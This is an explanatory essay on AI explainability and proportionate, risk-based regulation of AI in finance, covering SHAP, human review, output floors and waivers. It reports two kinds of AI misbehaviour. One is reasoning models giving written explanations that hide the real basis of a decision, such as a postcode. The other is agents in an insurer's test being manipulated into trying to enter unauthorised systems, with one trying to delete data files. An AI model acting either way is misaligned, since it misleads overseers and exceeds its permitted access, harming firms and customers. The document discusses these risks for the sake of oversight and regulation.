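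Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations. The most basic is inaccuracy. The explanation may not match what the model did, as with the 4,000 applicants above. Explanations can also be unstable, giving two nearly identical applicants quite different reasons. An explanation that holds for one group of borrowers may fail for a wider population.

There is no agreed standard for judging whether an explanation is correct, and this is harder to fix. A bank can check a model's default predictions against actual defaults, but if SHAP attributes a score to income and LIME attributes it to debt, no later event will show which was right. Validators can at least change the input identified in an explanation and check that the score moves as expected, but a technique can pass that test and still miss an interaction between inputs.

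A false explanation can look convincing. Lakkaraju and Bastani, whom the authors cite, showed that people can manipulate explanations of black box models to mislead users. A lender whose model used postcode as a proxy for ethnicity would have a motive to present an explanation that mentioned only income and debt. Even an honest bank can choose among techniques and baselines, and it may prefer the explanation that is easiest to defend. Explanations are therefore more trustworthy when an independent validator produces them for internal use than when a bank offers them in a dispute with a customer.

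### Language models that explain themselves

SHAP is poorly suited to large language models. A credit file may contain thousands of words, and the meaning of each depends on the others, so SHAP's score for each word wouldn't explain the model's answer. That answer may also vary between runs. An apparent alternative is to ask the model for its reasons, and many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

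Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in steps, and this improves their answers. But the model generates the text of those steps too, and it can produce a sensible argument that had little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an appealing explanation may not represent the model's internal process.

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's debts are too high. A validator changes only the postcode and reruns the application many times. If the model now usually recommends approval, the postcode affected the decision, although the written reasoning never mentioned it. The reasoning can still be useful, because each word the model writes can influence the next, and a reviewer may spot a wrong figure or a bad assumption in it. But a bank should test the reasoning before copying it into a refusal letter.

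Researchers can also look inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), whose work Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe, studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku using "attribution graphs", which partly trace the intermediate steps between a particular prompt and the response. These graphs are closer to what a validator wants because they concern the computation itself rather than the model's description of it.

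The method is still a long way from a routine bank control. Each graph covers one prompt and only part of the computation, and a bank that buys access to a model whose workings are secret can't produce a graph without the supplier's help. For now, a bank can often check a language model's answer more easily than it can explain it. If a summary cites the page of the accounts that a profit figure came from, a credit officer can check the figure in seconds, but still won't know why the model left out a lawsuit.

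### Whether supervisors should ask for explanations

Some firms would prefer regulators to assess the controls around a model, or whether its decisions are fair, accurate and lawful, regardless of how it reached them. Crisanto and colleagues report these proposals without adopting them. The case for judging a model by its outcomes is strong where results arrive quickly. For example, a bank soon learns whether a blocked card payment was fraudulent, so it can measure a fraud model's errors without knowing how the model works.

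Lending is different because defaults can take a year or more to appear, and the bank has no results at all for the people it refused. A model's good results in ordinary years are also weak evidence of how it will perform in a recession. Controls such as letting a loan officer overrule the model don't entirely avoid the problem, because the officer needs some idea of when the model is likely to be wrong.

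Outcomes are often better than explanations for detecting discrimination, since they can show that a model turns down one group far more often even when every stated reason looks neutral. But the CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a neutral policy, as a basis for liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Relying on outcomes alone would now give US borrowers less protection under that law than it might have before. Applicants also can't learn from approval rates why a bank refused them.

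The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because post hoc explanations can be unfaithful to the model they describe. The five limitations support her argument, as does the Shapley example, where the calculation was correct but left the most useful fact hidden. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that authorities could require interpretable models for critical decisions, but they would also allow black boxes with sufficiently informative explanations and, in some cases, waivers.

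Interpretable models have limits too. A decision tree with 500 branches is interpretable in principle, but few people could make sense of it. Simple models also perform poorly on free text and images, where neural networks have the clearest advantage. A lender that scores applicants on 20 or 30 financial facts has much less need for a neural network.

The drawback of Rudin's proposal depends on how much accuracy a bank loses by choosing a simpler model. Crisanto and colleagues say that complex systems often perform better but are harder to explain. But Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute noted in 2023 that complex models don't always predict better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite recent work on credit default that aims to improve both accuracy and interpretability by constraining a model's logic during training. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that its own use involves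 a trade-off between the two, although some uses do.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans of $10,000 each and loses 60% of the amount when a borrower defaults. If 3.2% of borrowers default when the bank selects them using an additive model, and 3.0% when it uses a neural network, the network prevents 20 defaults and saves $120,000. The extra validation the network needs could easily cost more than that. With a gap of two percentage points, the saving would be $1.2 million, and the bank would have a serious case for the network, provided the advantage also held up on data from a recession.

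## How strict the rules should be for different uses of AI

A bank that can't fully explain a model may still have good reason to use it for some purposes. Crisanto and colleagues favour proportionate, risk-based treatment, meaning requirements that grow stricter with the harm a use of AI could cause and that spare firms needless burdens. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends on what a firm uses it for, not on the technology itself.
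2. Official definitions of AI are broad enough to include basic statistical models that financial firms have used for many years.
3. If authorities applied uniform rules to everything within those definitions, they would burden many harmless uses.
4. Authorities should therefore make their requirements stricter as the potential harm increases, and leave trivial uses out.

Under the OECD's widely used definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A loan scorecard arguably qualifies, because a computer estimates its weights from past loans and then predicts who will default. A rule for all AI could therefore make a bank treat a scorecard with ten readable weights the way it would treat a neural network.

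The first premise is too strong. If only the use mattered, AI would need no guidance of its own. A scorecard and a neural network that decide on the same loans can do the same harm to applicants, but the bank is less likely to notice the network's mistakes. More accurately, the use determines how much a mistake matters, and the technology affects how easily the firm can find it. The conclusion still holds as long as firms consider both when they rate a model.

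Authorities also focus on different harms. The EU's AI Act and a Brazilian draft bill focus on people's rights, and both would ban the uses they classify as most dangerous. Qatar's central bank defines a high-risk system by the damage it could do to a firm's operations or the financial system.

### Four uses compared

Crisanto and his co-authors use summaries of internal meetings as their example of something to leave out of AI rules. If the summary gets a deadline wrong, someone who attended can correct it. But if a summary becomes the official record of why a credit committee approved a $5 million loan, the bank should treat the same software as part of its lending process.

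How strict the rules for a customer chatbot should be depends on what it can do and how many people use it. Some chatbots only describe products, while others track a customer's spending or carry out transactions. The Singaporean bank DBS has one that can process a loan application and pay out the money immediately. US regulators estimated that 37% of the country's population used a bank's chatbot in 2022, so even a small mistake about fees could affect a lot of customers.

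**Credit or life insurance underwriting.** A mistake in underwriting can deny someone a home loan or make life insurance unaffordable. The EU classes both uses as high-risk when they concern individuals. New York's financial regulator goes further, barring insurers from using AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show it doesn't discriminate unfairly or unlawfully. Reinsurers may face less scrutiny because their customers are insurers, not households.

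Banks don't use a regulatory capital model to refuse anyone a loan, so a test based on individual rights could miss it. But if the model underestimates risk, the bank may hold too little capital to survive a recession. Capital is expensive, so the bank also has a motive to prefer a model that gives low figures. These are good reasons for strict treatment, and Qatar's definition would probably cover such a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Basel Committee warned in 2001 against black boxes that a bank's own staff didn't understand well. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has nevertheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

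### Advice for three starting points

What Crisanto and colleagues recommend on model risk depends on the rules an authority already has.

An authority with general model risk management (MRM) rules has the least work to do. It could define basic concepts such as explainability, then say which qualities firms should look for in an explanation technique and how to judge whether it works.

Other authorities have MRM rules only for models used for regulatory purposes, such as calculating capital. Under these rules, a bank's capital model would face detailed checks, while its loan-approval model might not. Crisanto and his co-authors suggest that these authorities consider new MRM rules for every type of model, including AI.

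They give the same advice to authorities that have only general risk management rules with some elements of MRM. This is a bigger step for these authorities because they may have no requirements for inventories or independent validation to extend.

The paper's general message is that existing rules mostly suffice, but this advice implies more new regulation than that message suggests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities had model risk management guidelines, and that these usually concentrated on capital models. For most countries, following the advice would therefore mean considering new rules. Those rules could still be proportionate if they required little of firms with simple models.

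### Human intervention and skills

Crisanto and colleagues say that governance rules may need to specify what people do when AI makes or informs a decision. They distinguish a "human in the loop", who intervenes in the decision itself, from a "human on the loop", who intervenes during design and later reviews, and a "human in control", who makes the critical decisions.

They acknowledge that this can defeat the purpose of automation. In a hypothetical example, a bank that receives 10,000 loan applications a month and spends 15 minutes checking each AI decision needs 2,500 hours of staff time. If it checks only the 1,500 cases closest to the cut-off, it needs 375 hours. But this relies on the model to identify the close cases correctly. If the model misreads an applicant's income, it may score the applicant far from the cut-off, and staff would not check the decision. The bank should therefore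 also check a random sample of the remaining cases and let refused applicants appeal.

A human check is worthwhile only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the model for good reasons. The Financial Stability Board suggested in its June 2026 consultation that firms identify reviewers who approve everything without changes. It also recommended rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight. If a bank judges reviewers only by the number of files they close, they will probably approve the model's outputs without checking them properly.

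The expertise a firm needs should also depend on how it uses AI. Crisanto and colleagues don't expect firms to hire data scientists to fully understand a language model that they use only for low-risk tasks. For AI used in core business, they want authorities to consider clarifying what skills firms should have, including on the board. Directors need to know enough to question a neural network's decisions, even if they couldn't build one.

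### Tiers, waivers and output floors

In a paper Crisanto did not co-write, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues turn the general principle into more specific proposals. Firms would set explainability standards for different uses, based on the risk tiers that MRM rules already require. The highest standards would apply where a firm must justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where an error could be very expensive. One technique may not be enough for a complex model, so a bank might need SHAP for validators and counterfactuals for applicants.

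Developers would also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that tested a machine learning model for its trading business. The new model didn't consistently outperform the existing one, and its training data weren't representative of the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let authorities waive part of the explainability standard if a complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly better". The model could fall only slightly short, and the authority would also consider how risky its use was. The bank would need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs remain consistent, better data governance and closer human oversight. It might also need a circuit breaker, which automatically stops the model in extreme or unexpected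 conditions.

A circuit breaker is more useful for decisions whose errors show up quickly. A bank can switch off a faulty fraud model and limit the damage to a few hours of payments. With a faulty mortgage model, the bank may make thousands of 20-year loans before defaults reveal the problem. The bank would also have to keep its old scorecard or enough trained underwriters to replace the model when it is switched off.

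Authorities could ban complex AI from banks' capital models, but banks would then have less reason to develop models that might measure risk better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, allowing complex AI only for certain risks and exposures or applying a tighter output floor.

An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Banks calculate this requirement from risk-weighted assets, which are their loans and other assets adjusted for risk. The floor sets the lowest total of risk-weighted assets a bank can use, as a percentage of the total under the regulator's standard method.

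Suppose the standard method gives a bank $1,000 million of risk-weighted assets and its AI model gives $600 million. If the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the total, hypothetical floors of 70% and 85% would have these effects:

| Calculation | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| AI model without a floor | $600 million | $48 million |
| AI model with a 70% floor | $700 million | $56 million |
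| AI model with an 85% floor | $850 million | $68 million |
| Standard method | $1,000 million | $80 million |

The tighter floor protects the bank from a model that badly underestimates risk, even if nobody can explain the error. But if the model is right, the bank must hold $20 million more than its risks justify. The floor can also encourage risk-taking. The bank could replace safe loans with riskier ones until the model's total reached $850 million, and its requirement wouldn't rise as long as the standard method treated both kinds of loan the same.

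### Objections to risk-based treatment

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the irony that, under risk ratings, banks must explain the most about the complex models that are hardest to explain. This is less of a problem if a simpler model does the job nearly as well, because the extra requirements give the bank a reason to choose it. If the complex model is much better, a waiver might help. The Financial Stability Board takes a firmer line on the remaining cases, saying that if extra controls can't bring the risk within the firm's limits, the firm should consider a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if it performs worse.

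Firms rate the risk of their own models, and a manager who wants to launch a product quickly has an incentive to call its model low-risk. Legislators can remove some of this discretion by listing high-risk uses, as the EU has done, but a list may miss new ones. Supervisors can also compare the ratings that different banks give to similar models and question the outliers.

Even an honest firm may rate an AI agent's risk too low if it looks only at the agent's task. The Financial Stability Board warns that an agent doing unimportant work may still have access to sensitive data. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the Board's final report includes a large life insurer that found this kind of danger in testing. People could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete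 data files. Firms should therefore rate an agent by what it can access as well as by its task.

Rating each use of AI separately can also miss risks that build up across firms. If 50 banks use the same supplier's model to summarise customer complaints, each may reasonably rate the use as low-risk. A faulty update could then make all 50 overlook the same problem. Better ratings within each bank wouldn't reveal this shared risk, because no bank can see what the others use. Authorities would have to combine the banks' inventories and look for common suppliers. Crisanto and colleagues think the concentration of cloud and AI services in a few large companies strengthens the case for supervising those companies directly, where the law allows it.

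Flexible guidance can leave firms unsure what they may do. Crisanto and his co-authors recognise that firms may hold back billions in investment until they know which uses regulators will restrict. The proposed waivers are also unclear, since one supervisor might consider a 5% improvement significant and another might not. More detailed rules would help firms plan but could soon become outdated. Some authorities have tried to learn from firms before writing rules. Hong Kong's banking regulator, for example, set up a "sandbox" in 2024 where banks could test generative AI with supervisors' feedback, and has since opened it to other financial sectors. Firms that do not take part in a sandbox still need published guidance.

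### What authorities have done

In July 2025, the IAIS published a paper on supervising insurers' use of AI. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, insurers should be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where they affect customers or solvency. One option is to use complex AI only to challenge and refine traditional models. An insurer could set premiums with its usual pricing table, run a neural network alongside it, and have actuaries investigate where the two differ. The insurer would get some of the network's benefits without charging anyone a price it couldn't explain.

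In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority has had model risk principles for banks since May 2023, under which a lack of explainability is one factor that makes a model complex. Singapore's central bank has relied on high-level principles from 2018, which say firms should give customers a way to query AI decisions and ask for a review. In March 2026, a consortium it convened published a toolkit with more practical advice on managing AI risk.

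The stricter regimes are not yet fully in force. Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027, and the EU's main duties for high-risk credit and insurance systems follow in December 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether these rules will reduce harm or what they will cost. The EU will require more of a system's provider than of a firm that only uses it, but the firm will still have to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs.

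The Financial Stability Board has written non-binding guidance for all types of financial firm. The board consulted on 12 "sound practices" in June 2026, and respondents included the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the AI Standards Lab (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, welcomed the consultation (GFMA, 2026). The final version appeared on 15 October. DIGIT reports that it covers agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers in more detail. It also keeps the principle that large firms and critical functions may need stronger safeguards than small firms and low-risk uses.

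The practices may matter more than their voluntary status implies. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises financial firms to compare their governance with the practices because these are likely to influence supervisors. An examiner could ask a bank why it hasn't adopted a practice that most of its competitors follow. However, lawyers at Orrick (2026) noted that the board hadn't designed the consultation version to deal with the risks of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, although some of the practices would help.

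### Whether supervisors have the skills

Under risk-based rules, supervisors have to judge whether a bank has rated a model correctly, whether its explanation is good enough and whether a waiver is justified. Crisanto and colleagues say that authorities will need skills similar to those of the firms they oversee, and they describe hiring, training and keeping AI experts as essential. They add that the same expertise can help authorities make fuller use of AI in their own supervision.

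Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training staff will be difficult. Supervisors may struggle to understand even inherently interpretable models, and the techniques for explaining black-box models are even harder to understand. An untrained examiner may accept a neat SHAP ranking without thinking to ask about combinations of inputs.

Better tools could help. The Financial Stability Board describes Project Noor, in which the BIS Innovation Hub is working with authorities from Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia on a prototype that would let supervisors test banks' models independently. This should make supervisors less reliant on explanations chosen by the banks, but someone would still have to decide which tests to run and recognise a suspicious result.

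A shortage of skills also affects how strict the rules should be. An authority with few AI specialists will find it much easier to check whether a bank used a simple model or applied an output floor than to judge a waiver request. It might reasonably start with firmer limits on high-risk uses and allow more exceptions as its staff gain experience. Banks would lose some useful models in the meantime, but the authority would avoid approving models it couldn't assess.
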